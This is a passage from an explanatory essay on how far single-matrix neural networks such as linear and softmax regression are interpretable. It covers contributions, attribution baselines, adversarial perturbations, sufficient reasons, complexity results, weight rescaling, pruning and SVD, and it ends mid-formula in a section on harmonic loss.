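# How far a single input-output matrix makes a neural network interpretable

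## Networks that consist of one matrix

A neural network is a function that passes a list of input numbers through one or more layers of arithmetic and returns a list of output numbers. Training adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic until the outputs fit a set of examples. Most networks in use today have many layers between input and output, called hidden layers. The quantities these layers compute have no names, because no designer chose what they should stand for.

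Some neural networks have no hidden layer. A single trained matrix, which is a table of numbers, turns the inputs into the outputs, and each entry links one input to one output. Researchers often present such a network as one that a person can understand, in contrast to a deep network. The contrast is partly right, but how far it holds depends on what one hopes to learn from the matrix, and judging that requires first knowing what the matrix does.

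### From inputs to scores

Write x for the list of inputs x1, x2 and so on. To produce one output, the network multiplies every input by a number, adds up the products, and adds a fixed offset. Doing this for all outputs at once gives the formula

z = Wx + b

where W is the matrix, b the list of offsets and z the list of results. Each row of W holds all the numbers that lead into one output, and each column holds all the numbers that lead out of one input. A single entry is a weight: it tells how much the output changes when the input rises by one unit. Weight times input value is the contribution of that input in a given case. The sum of the contributions, plus the offset, is the output's score, which the literature also calls a logit.

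Two old statistical methods are networks with a single matrix. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) begins with one of them, linear regression, which goes back to Legendre and Gauss in the first decade of the nineteenth century. The book's example predicts a house's price as one weight times the area, plus another weight times the age, plus an offset. Drawn as a network, this is two inputs connected directly to one output. The offset is the predicted price of a house with no area and no age. No such house exists, but without the offset the formula could only express linear functions that pass through the origin.

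The second method sorts things into categories and needs one output for each. Zhang and colleagues take a grey image of two by two pixels that shows a cat, a chicken or a dog. Four inputs and three outputs make twelve weights and three offsets. The three scores are not yet probabilities, since they may be negative and need not sum to one, so the network applies an activation function, a fixed nonlinear function with nothing in it to train. For several categories the usual choice is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

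probability of output k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all outputs j)

The output with the highest score also gets the highest probability. For a single yes-or-no output the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), does the same job of squeezing a score into the range between 0 and 1. With a softmax the method is softmax regression, with a sigmoid it is logistic regression. In both, W remains the only trained matrix, although the softmax ties the outputs to one another and so complicates the reading of the weights. (Some networks also put a fixed, untrained transformation in front of the matrix, and then x stands for whatever that transformation delivers.)

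A toy network makes the terms concrete. It has three inputs, three outputs A, B and C, and no offsets. The rows of its matrix are A = (2, 0, −1), B = (1, 1, 0) and C = (−1, 0, 2). For the input (1, 1, 0) the contributions are these:

| Output | From x1 = 1 | From x2 = 1 | From x3 = 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 × 1 = 0 | −1 × 0 = 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 2 |
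| C | −1 × 1 = −1 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 | −1 |

A and B tie, but A's score comes entirely from x1, while B's comes equally from x1 and x2. A softmax would turn the scores into probabilities of about 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024.

### Stacked linear layers are still one matrix

It might seem that a second layer would already end the simple case. It does not, as long as both layers are linear. Suppose the first layer computes h = Vx + c and the second computes z = Uh + d. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

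z = U(Vx + c) + d = (UV)x + (Uc + d)

and this is a single-matrix network with W = UV and b = Uc + d. Each entry of UV adds up all the routes from one input to one output, multiplying the two weights along each route. The extra layer gains nothing, and it can even cost something. If the middle layer has only one unit, every row of UV is a multiple of the same row, so no such pair of layers could reproduce the toy matrix above.

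*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a transformer, the standard design for language models, with all its inner layers removed. One remaining matrix turns the current token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of internal numbers, and another turns those numbers into a score for every possible next token. The internal numbers have no obvious meaning, but this does not matter, because the two matrices multiply into a single table with a score for each pair of tokens. At best, this table approximates how likely each token is to follow each other one. Full-sized transformers also contain this product, as a direct path that bypasses all the layers, and according to Elhage and colleagues it often helps with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

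A network can also have a nonlinear function between its layers, most commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a ReLU is applied to h, the substitution above no longer works, and in general no single matrix reproduces the network.

### The argument for transparency

In the toy network, the weight linking x1 to A is 2, so raising x1 by one raises A's score by two. This holds for all values of x1, x2 and x3, because no term in the sum contains more than one input. No intermediate variables give x1 another route to A. Listing the contributions and adding them therefore accounts for the whole score.

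In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) draw each kind of model as a diagram of components and ask which components have a meaning that a person could state. In most deep networks, only the inputs and outputs do, and the neurons in between may mean nothing to an outsider. In a linear model, the inputs, outputs, weights and offsets usually all have such a meaning, and each weight represents the strength of association between one input and the output. They therefore call linear models "a canonical example of an intrinsically interpretable model".

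The explanation is also exact. For deep networks, a common substitute is a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel would affect the output if it changed slightly. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that such a map is valid only locally, so moving one pixel may produce a very different map. In a single-matrix network, the map for an output's score is that output's row of W, which is the same for every input.

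One can even recover the matrix without looking inside the network. Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Compiling to linear neurons*. Any input is a weighted sum of basic inputs, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A linear function's output is the same weighted sum of its outputs for the basic inputs, so those outputs determine the whole function. For the input (1, 0, 0), the toy network outputs the first column of W, (2, 1, −1). The inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give the other two columns. A network with offsets needs one more test, with all inputs at zero. This method fails for nonlinear functions.

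One can accept this arithmetic and still dispute that a person understands a network just because every link in it is visible. Tull and colleagues themselves note that, in practice, people tend to call a linear model truly interpretable only if few of its weights are nonzero.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton challenges that step. He argues that "interpretable" has no agreed meaning, and that the claim about linear models and deep networks is true under some meanings and false under others. He distinguishes several kinds of transparency, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses to sort its candidate models.

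One kind of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. The toy network is easily simulatable because it needs only nine multiplications. In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025), a single matrix from 784 pixels to 10 digits correctly classified 92.5% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. That matrix has 7,840 weights, too many for a person to work through in their head. Lipton concludes that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent in this sense than a compact neural network.

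Decomposability requires instead that each input, weight and step of the calculation have its own intuitive explanation. A matrix of any size can meet this requirement, but only if its inputs are meaningful. Heavily processed or anonymous inputs do not qualify, and arguably neither do pixels. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) give the usual rule for linear models, that the sign of a weight shows the direction of an input's influence and its size the degree, but they add that a pixel in isolation gives no useful clue to why a classifier made its decision. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* presents the weights of its conventionally trained MNIST matrix as an example of a network that does not appear interpretable, even though each weight connects a known pixel to a known digit. Lipton also warns that weights can look intuitive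 and still be fragile. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes inputs for old age or weak immunity.

Lipton also counts transparency of the training method, which linear models seem uncontroversially to have. In linear regression, a formula gives the best weights directly, and Zhang and colleagues show that these weights are unique as long as no input is an exact linear combination of the others. Deep networks have no comparable guarantee. But a person may know how the weights were found without having any idea what they mean.

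Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep ones, partly because a linear model often needs elaborate hand-made inputs to match the accuracy of a deep network, which can start from raw inputs that people recognise. The linear model's matrix then stays simple because the complexity has moved into its inputs.

Experiments have also tested whether visible weights help people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression model. In the first experiment, participants saw a model with either two or eight inputs, and only some of them could see its weights. Everyone saw the same predictions. People who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at guessing what it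 would predict, which is simulatability in roughly Lipton's sense, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. When the model badly overpriced two unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the mistake.

The likely cause is information overload. The gap nearly disappeared in a later experiment when the researchers added a line of text saying that the apartments were unusual. In an unplanned analysis, participants who saw all eight weights were also the worst at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than those who saw no weights. The participants were laypeople doing a short online task, and an engineer with more time might do better. Still, the result counts against assuming that people understand the weights they can see, even in a matrix this small.

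A further distinction applies to all of these: a local explanation covers a single decision, and a global one covers the whole model. In the toy example, x3 contributed nothing to any score, so a correct local explanation of the input (1, 1, 0) can leave it out. A global explanation that left it out would be badly wrong, since x3 has the largest weight in C's row. The matrix is better suited to local explanation than to global. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) look for the smallest set of inputs that settles a yes-or-no decision whatever the remaining inputs are. For one given case, a computer can find such a set quickly in any linear model. Finding a smallest set that works for every case is coNP-complete, which means that no method is fast in general unless P = NP. Lipton is right that a linear model's weights are the same in every case, but some questions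 about the model's overall behaviour remain hard to answer because the answer depends on how all the weights combine.

The toy network's inputs have no names, so the meaning of a weight of 2 is unclear until someone says what x1 measures and in which units. The matrix also doesn't show whether that 2 reflects a relationship between x1 and the output in the training data or only x1's correlation with other inputs. The scores are easy to follow because they are sums, but a sigmoid or softmax may be applied to them, thousands of outputs may compete, and most networks have a nonlinear layer between the inputs and the scores.

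## What can be worked out exactly from the matrix

If the inputs x change by a list of amounts d, the new scores are W(x + d) + b, which equals the old scores plus Wd. In the toy network, lowering x1 by one and raising x3 by one lowers A's score by 3, lowers B's by 1 and raises C's by 3, whatever the inputs were before. One multiplication by W therefore gives the exact effect of any input change on the scores.

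### Changes with no effect and changes with the largest effect

The changes d that leave every score the same are those for which Wd = 0, and they form the null space of W. The toy network has no such change apart from d = 0, but it would have some without output C. For example, d = (1, −1, 2) adds 2 − 2 = 0 to A's score and 1 − 1 = 0 to B's. Any matrix with more inputs than outputs has nonzero changes like this. With 784 pixels and 10 digits, at least 774 of the 784 independent directions of change have no effect on any score. Very different images can therefore receive identical scores, and W determines exactly which ones do.

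One can also ask for the worst case. If each input may move by at most e, a score rises most when every input with a positive weight moves up by e and every input with a negative weight moves down by e. The score then shifts by

e × (sum of the absolute weights in that row)

and no other combination of moves shifts it further. For output A the limit is 3e. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, it is e × m × n, so it grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves more than before. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If 784 weights are equally large, randomly signed changes typically shift the score by about 28 times the effect of one input (28 is the square root of 784), while the worst case shifts it by 784 times that effect.

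*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this sum to explain why small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier fail. Its simplest test used a logistic regression that distinguished threes from sevens in MNIST with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowered the model's score for the correct digit raised the error rate to 99%. A shift of 0.25 is easy to see, but MNIST pixels mostly represent either ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits. The attack needed only the signs of the weights, so a model whose weights are all visible can still be fragile.

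Goodfellow and colleagues add that a network with a hidden layer can at least represent a function that stays flat around each training image. A single matrix cannot do this and still tell the images apart, because a given change to the input changes its output by the same amount whatever the image. This also makes its weights easy to read. When they attacked classifiers for all ten digits, a network with only a softmax layer misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a deeper network 89.4%. The comparison makes the deeper network look somewhat more robust than it is, because the attack only approximates the worst case for deep networks.

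Goodfellow and colleagues thought that a person would not recognise the pattern of changes in the experiment with threes and sevens as having to do with those digits. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reply that it looks roughly like the difference between the average three and the average seven. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, explain that the resemblance is hard to see because the attack keeps only the sign of each weight, so it changes a border pixel with a weight near zero as much as a pixel in the middle of the digit.

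Galloway and colleagues also trained the model with its initial weights set to the difference between the two average digits and with a penalty on large weights. The error rate under the same attack fell from 99% to 59%, while the error rate on unaltered images rose from 1.6% to 4%. Much of the fragility therefore came from how the weights were trained, although the model was still not robust.

Researchers have warned against judging a model by its error at a single e, the largest change allowed to any input. With a single matrix there is no need to, because the smallest e that can bring a yes-or-no decision to its threshold can be calculated exactly. It is the absolute score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, provided the inputs may leave their usual range. For example, if an image has a score of 6 and the model's absolute weights sum to 40, the smallest e is 0.15. Dividing all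 the weights and the offset by ten does not change this value, because the score and the sum of the absolute weights shrink by the same factor.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

An attribution method assigns each input a number for its share in an output. The many methods designed for deep networks often disagree there, but *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that several give the same answer on a linear model. One method multiplies each input by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. Occlusion sets the input to zero and records how far the output drops. LRP and DeepLIFT pass the output backwards through the layers. On a linear model, all four give weight times input, the contribution defined earlier, if DeepLIFT uses zero as its reference value.

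Other methods compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that someone has to choose. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduces integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiply the result by the distance travelled. In a single-matrix network the gradient is the same at every point of that line, so each input receives

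weight × (input value − baseline value)

and these numbers add up to the score minus the baseline's score.

When the inputs are independent, Shapley values, which come from game theory, give the same formula, with the average input as the baseline. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected score when that input is revealed, taken over every order in which the inputs can be revealed one at a time. Revealing x1 replaces its mean with its actual value and leaves the rest of the expected score unchanged. The expected score therefore changes by the weight times the difference between the two, whichever inputs were revealed before. If the inputs are correlated, the formula fails because revealing x1 also changes the expected values of the others.

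On a linear model, these methods can therefore give different results only if they use different baselines, but the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Take a model with four inputs that can each be 0 or 1, weights (5, 3, 1, −2) and an offset of −2. It outputs yes if the score is at least zero. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the score is 5 + 3 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 7.

| Baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Score of the baseline |
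|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| All one half | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| All ones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Each row adds up to 7 when the baseline's score is included, and each is a correct account of the same decision. x4 contributes nothing with the first baseline and is the only input that contributes with the last. The middle row gives the Shapley values if each input has a 50% chance of being 1. There, x4 gets credit because it could have counted against the answer but did not.

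Zero is a natural baseline when it means that something is absent. In an image, zero usually means black, so a black pixel never receives any credit, even if the digit would look different with ink there. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that a baseline with an output close to zero has the advantage that the attributions divide up the output itself. In the example, the all-zero baseline has a score of −2, so the shares add up to 9, two more than the input's score.

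### The smallest reason and the smallest change

Someone affected by a decision may care less about the score than about what determined the decision or what would reverse it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper. The author might ask for the smallest revision that would get the paper accepted, or for a few features that guaranteed its rejection whatever else it contained. Those features are a sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that fixes the decision regardless of the other inputs.

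In the four-input model, x1 = 1 is a sufficient reason by itself. Even with the least favourable values for the other inputs (x2 = 0, x3 = 0 and x4 = 1), the score is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, which is still a yes. Reversing the decision takes two flips. Flipping x1 alone lowers the score to 2, and flipping x2 as well lowers it to −1.

Barceló and colleagues find both answers by sorting. For a yes decision, the importance of an input is its weight if the input is 1, and minus its weight if the input is 0. This is how far the score falls when that input flips. (For a no decision the signs reverse.) The procedure ranks the inputs from most to least important and works down the list:

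| Input | Importance | Score after flipping the inputs so far | Lowest possible score with the inputs so far held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 7 | −4 |
| x1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| x4 | 2 | −3 | 6 |
| x3 | 1 | −4 | 7 |

The smallest change is complete after x2, when the third column drops below zero. The smallest sufficient reason is complete after x1, when the last column reaches zero or more. No smaller set of inputs would work in either case, because replacing an input with a more important one never makes a set less effective.

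The two answers identify different sets of inputs. The input x1 = 1 correctly explains the decision, but changing x1 alone would not have altered it, because x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 together are also a sufficient reason, as are x2 = 1 and x4 = 0 together. A person who hears only the shortest reason could easily conclude that x1 was necessary.

### How the work grows with the number of inputs

A person can check all 16 possible inputs of this model by hand. Each additional input doubles that number, so for larger models it matters whether a shortcut like sorting exists. Barceló and colleagues determined this for several kinds of model with binary inputs and one yes-or-no output:

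| Question | Single matrix | Multilayer ReLU network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (Sigma-2-p) | NP-complete |
| Is a given set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | Polynomial time |
| With some inputs held fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | #P-complete | #P-complete | Polynomial time |

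Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no method finds one quickly in every case unless P = NP. For a coNP-complete problem, a proposed counterexample is quick to check. Finding the smallest sufficient reason in a multilayer network is harder still, because there are exponentially many sets to consider and even checking one is coNP-complete. These difficulties arise even in networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

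The table supports the common belief that linear models are easier to explain than deep networks, except in its last row. In the four-input model, 11 of the 16 input combinations get a yes. Counting these combinations in a large model is as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit, a standard #P-complete problem. Decision trees allow quick counting, but finding their smallest sufficient reasons is hard, so neither type of model is easier to explain in every respect.

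Even counting can be practical with a single matrix. If the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, a program can go through the inputs one by one and keep a table of how many combinations lead to each possible total. The table stays small because many combinations share a total. Barceló and colleagues also show that a program can approximate the count to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Under standard assumptions, neither method works for multilayer networks in general.

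Shapley values are also easier to compute for the score than for the decision. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that add up a separate function of each input, of which linear models are the simplest case. For a linear score with independent inputs, the short formula above gives the Shapley values. Computing them exactly for the yes-or-no decision is #P-complete, because the decision jumps from no to yes when the score crosses zero, and this jump is not a sum of separate effects. One remedy is to round the weights, which keeps a table of possible totals manageable when each input has only a few possible values.

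### Reasons that hold for every input

So far each explanation has concerned one input. Finding a smallest set that settles the decision for every input is harder, and the four-input model shows why. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), knowing x1 is enough, but a set that works for all 16 inputs must contain all four variables. Even x3, with its weight of only 1, decides the outcome when x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x4 = 1, because the score is then −1 if x3 = 0 and 0 if x3 = 1.

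If the offset is lowered from −2 to −3, the weight of x3 is still 1, but x3 never changes a decision because the other inputs can no longer leave the score exactly one point short. Finding this out requires searching the combinations of the other weights for a particular total, which is the subset-sum problem, another standard hard problem. Bassan and colleagues, in their comparison of local and global explanations, prove that for linear models with binary inputs, detecting such redundant inputs and checking whether a given set of inputs always determines the decision are both coNP-complete. According to *Additive Models Explained*, redundancy is easy to detect with continuous inputs, because an input is redundant only if its weight is zero.

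Finding a smallest set of features that determines the output for every input is coNP-complete for both a single matrix and a deep network, so the matrix loses its advantage for this kind of explanation. For the multilayer network, this task is easier than finding a smallest sufficient reason for one input, because only one minimal set can work for every input, whereas a single decision may have exponentially many minimal reasons.

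### Short explanations that usually hold

None of these results measures how well a person understands a model. Barceló and colleagues present theirs as a test of whether a formal notion of interpretability agrees with popular belief, and do not claim that the notion is the right one. Under the usual assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, worst-case hardness does imply that no person or program can answer the question quickly for every model of that type. But it implies little about a particular model, which may be small or happen to be simple.

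A fast method can still return an answer that nobody can take in. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 binary inputs. The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the answer is yes if the total reaches 1,250. When all inputs are 1, sorting quickly finds a smallest sufficient reason, but it contains 251 inputs. By comparison, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological studies in which people could hold about seven items in short-term memory and reason about only four or five interacting variables.

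Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore require only that the decision stay the same with high probability when the remaining inputs take random values. In their example, if each of the other inputs has a 50% chance of being 1, fixing x1 = 1 alone gives a yes with a probability above 0.999999, which is almost as reliable as fixing 251 inputs.

Even for a linear model, it is hard to find the smallest set of inputs that, when held fixed, preserves the decision with an exact probability. The problem becomes tractable if the required probability may vary slightly. An algorithm for this relaxed version first picks a target at random within the permitted margin, which makes a hard borderline case unlikely. It then ranks the inputs by importance, holds the top few fixed, draws random values for the rest and records how often the decision stays the same. A binary search finds how many inputs must stay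 fixed to reach the target. The running time is polynomial, but the algorithm already takes a lot of computation with 500 inputs, a margin of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure.

The guarantee also depends on each free input being 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. If each of the 999 small inputs were 1 only a fifth of the time, about 200 of them would be 1. The model needs 250, so x1 = 1 would almost never be enough for a yes. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave the case of unequal probabilities open. Even so, Koriche and colleagues (September 2026) call the guarantee the main positive result on probabilistic explanations that they know of. The corresponding problems are NP-hard for decision trees and even harder for neural networks.

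Another difficulty is that knowing more about an input can make its decision less certain. The four-input model answers yes to 11 of its 16 inputs, including (1, 1, 1, 1). Fixing x4 at 1, its value in that input, lowers the share of yes answers from 11 in 16 to 10 in 16. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that this cannot happen when one averages the probability over all inputs. For decision trees, one can then find in polynomial time a set of inputs that reaches the required average and from which none can be dropped, while the same task for a single decision is NP-hard. For neural networks, the averaged task is also tractable if a fixed data set supplies the inputs. Rare exceptions also have little effect on an average. In the four-input model, x3 changes the decision in only one of the eight combinations of the other inputs, but this makes it indispensable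 under the strict definition.

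## Ways to inspect the matrix

Sufficient reasons and smallest changes are useful to someone who already has a precise question. Someone opening an unfamiliar matrix usually starts by looking at the weights in a table or an image. Each layout makes some facts easy to see and others easy to miss.

### Contributions to one score

A table of contributions lists the weight times the input value for every link in a single case, as in the toy example at the start. Sorting the table by size shows which inputs account for most of a score in that case.

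The weights alone do not show how much each input contributes to the output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes the size and sign of a linear model's weights as a direct indication of contribution, which is true only if the inputs have similar values. The apartment model of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. For an apartment with one bathroom and 788 square feet, the bathroom adds $350,000 and the area adds $788,000, although the bathroom weight is 350 times as large.

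A sorted table can mislead when contributions cancel. If one input adds 900 to a score and another subtracts 890, they top the list, yet together they change the score by only 10. Correlated inputs often produce such pairs. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) gives an example from superconductivity data, where the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass carry similar information but have weights of opposite sign.

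### Rows as templates

If the inputs are pixels, one can draw a row of W as an image, with positive weights in red and negative ones in blue. Multiplying this template by an input image, pixel by pixel, gives a second image that shows how much each pixel contributes to the score. These contributions add up to the score before the offset is added.

Hello Deep Learning's *Linear combinations* (2023) builds such a template to tell sevens from threes by subtracting the average three from the average seven, with no other training. Red areas are where sevens usually have more ink, and blue areas are where threes do. When a positive score counts as a seven, the template classifies 82.2% of the test images correctly.

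Most of the errors came from the offset, which the template image does not include. The average three scored −10.8 and the average seven scored 0.8, so a dividing line at zero was too close to the sevens. Moving the line to about −5, halfway between the two averages, raised the accuracy to 97.0% without changing any weights.

A little algebra explains why the halfway point works. Write m3 and m7 for the two average images, a·b for the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of two images, and |a|² for a·a. An image x is closer to m7 than to m3 exactly when

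x·(m7 − m3) > (|m7|² − |m3|²) / 2

and the halfway line puts the threshold at this point. The threshold is negative because |m3|² is larger than |m7|², roughly because threes contain more ink. With the right offset, this matrix assigns each image to the nearer average.

Trained rows rarely have a simple meaning, and even when a row looks like a digit, its score does not measure how closely an image resembles that digit. Doubling an image's brightness doubles its score before the offset is added, without changing the image's shape. If pixels range from 0 to 1, the highest-scoring image has full ink wherever the weight is positive and none wherever it is negative, and it may not look like any digit. With several outputs, the decision depends on the differences between rows, so a pattern shared by all rows does not affect it.

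### Columns as the influence of one input

Reading down a column of W shows how one input affects every output. In the toy network, the column of x1 is (2, 1, −1), so increasing x1 raises A and B and lowers C. The column of x2 is (0, 1, 0), so x2 affects only B. If a column is all zeros, its input has no effect on any output.

Columns are most informative when each input is meaningful by itself. In Elhage and colleagues' table of token pairs from a transformer without inner layers, the column for "Barack" contains the score of every next token. Only one token is active at a time, so no other column has to be added. But the column for an MNIST pixel contains ten numbers that mean little without those of the neighbouring pixels.

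Large numbers in a column do not always indicate a large influence. A column of (5, 5, 5) raises all three scores equally, so the softmax returns the same probabilities as before.

### Putting the inputs on one scale

The apartment model's weights are hard to compare because one is in dollars per bathroom and the other in dollars per square foot. A common remedy is to measure each input by how many standard deviations it lies above or below its mean. The predictions stay the same if each weight changes to

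rescaled weight = original weight × standard deviation of the input

and the offset absorbs the means. Suppose that the number of bathrooms has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the area one of 400 square feet. The rescaled weights are then $175,000 and $400,000, so a typical difference in area changes the price more than a typical difference in bathrooms. Measuring the area in square metres would raise its original weight to about $10,800 but leave its rescaled weight at $400,000.

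The rescaled weights depend on the set of cases as well as the model. Among apartments of nearly equal size, the rescaled weight of area would be close to zero, although the model would still add $1,000 to the price per square foot. Rare inputs also look unimportant. A yes-or-no input that is present in 1% of cases has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a weight of 50 shrinks to 5, even though the input adds 50 whenever it is present.

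Multiplying each weight by its input's standard deviation changes the image of the weights even though pixels already share a unit. An edge pixel that is blank in every training image has a standard deviation of zero, so its rescaled weight is zero whatever its weight in the matrix.

### Removing weights

A matrix with fewer nonzero weights takes less time to read. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) measures a linear model's complexity by the number and size of its nonzero weights. One can prune the matrix after training by setting small weights to zero, or penalize large weights during training.

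The form of the penalty affects how many weights end at zero. A penalty on the absolute weights, known as the lasso, pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so weights that improve accuracy too little end at exactly zero. A penalty on the squared weights, known as ridge regression, pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it produces many small weights but few zeros.

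Pruning can remove something essential. Dropping all weights of size 1 or less from the toy matrix leaves only the links from x1 to A and from x3 to C. Output B then has no inputs, and for the input (1, 1, 0) A wins 2 to 0 instead of tying with B. Pruning the apartment model by raw weight would remove the area first. The absolute weight times the largest absolute value of its input is a better guide to what one can safely drop, because removing a weight changes a score by at most this product.

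A zero produced by a penalty means the model can do without that input, given the others. The input may still be closely related to the output, for instance if another input carries the same information. The pattern of weights can also depend on the penalty strength the designer chose. In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, ridge regression made the weights more stable, but changing the penalty strength could drastically alter their pattern with little effect on predictive accuracy.

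### Splitting the matrix into patterns

In the methods so far, each weight belongs to one input and one output. The singular value decomposition (SVD) instead writes the matrix as a sum of parts that can each involve all inputs and outputs. Each part has an input pattern, an output pattern and a strength (its singular value). Applying a part means multiplying the input by the input pattern, entry by entry, and adding up the products. This sum times the strength is the amount of the output pattern added to the scores. All patterns have length 1, and the input patterns are perpendicular to one another, as are the output patterns.

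The toy matrix has three parts:

| Strength | Input pattern (x1, x2, x3) | Output pattern (A, B, C) | Share of the squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | (0.75, 0.09, −0.65) | (0.70, 0.27, −0.66) | 80% |
| 1.38 | (0.51, 0.56, 0.66) | (0.26, 0.77, 0.58) | 16% |
| 0.70 | (0.42, −0.83, 0.37) | (0.67, −0.58, 0.47) | 4% |

In the strongest part, A's score rises and C's falls when x1 is high and x3 is low. In the second part, all three inputs push in the same direction, mainly towards B. The third part is harder to describe.

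A pattern that is weak overall can still decide particular cases, so keeping only the strongest part of the matrix can change the result even though that part accounts for 80% of the squared weights. For the input (1, 1, 0), the full matrix gives scores of 2, 2 and −1, while the strongest part alone gives about 1.8, 0.7 and −1.7. The tie between A and B disappears because the strongest part almost entirely omits the link from x2 to B, which is x2's only influence.

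The patterns are also not always unique. One can reverse the signs of both patterns in a part without changing the matrix, so only their relation has a meaning. A more serious ambiguity arises when two singular values are close. Take these two matrices:

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Singular values | Input patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1.01, 0) | (0, 0.99) | 1.01 and 0.99 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
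| Q | (1, 0.01) | (0.01, 1) | 1.01 and 0.99 | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) |

No entry of P differs from the corresponding entry of Q by more than 0.01, and the two networks behave almost identically. Yet the SVD of P suggests that the network treats its inputs separately, while the SVD of Q suggests that it works with their sum and difference. If the singular values were exactly equal, infinitely many pairs of patterns would be equally correct. The toy network's singular values are far enough apart to avoid this problem, but its patterns would still change if someone measured x1 in another unit.

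Requiring patterns to be perpendicular is mathematically convenient, but the mechanisms a network has learned may overlap. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) drop this requirement and choose the parts according to how the network uses them. Their method trains a set of components that add up to the original weights. For each input, it estimates how much each component matters to the output, keeps only the most important ones and trains these to reproduce the output alone. A penalty on the singular values keeps each component simple. On three kinds of small networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered the mechanisms with small errors. In one of these networks, each component corresponded to a single input feature. But the method requires a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings, and Braun and colleagues had not yet applied it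 beyond toy models.

### Two matrices with the same accuracy

How readable a matrix is also depends on how it was trained. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* compares the conventionally trained MNIST matrix mentioned earlier with a second one of the same size, trained on the same data for the same number of passes but with a different loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Test accuracy was 92.50% with the usual cross-entropy loss and 92.49% with the new harmonic loss, a difference of one image in the 10,000-image test set. When the rows are drawn as images, those from harmonic training look like the ten digits, while those from cross-entropy training do not. Most of the harmonic weights near the edge are almost exactly zero, but the cross-entropy weights there are not close to zero.

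Both losses equal −log p_c, where p_c is the probability given to the correct digit c. The difference lies in how the probabilities arise. With cross-entropy, they come from the softmax of the scores. For one image, the rate at which the loss changes with the weight from pixel i to digit k is

(p_k − t_k) × x_i

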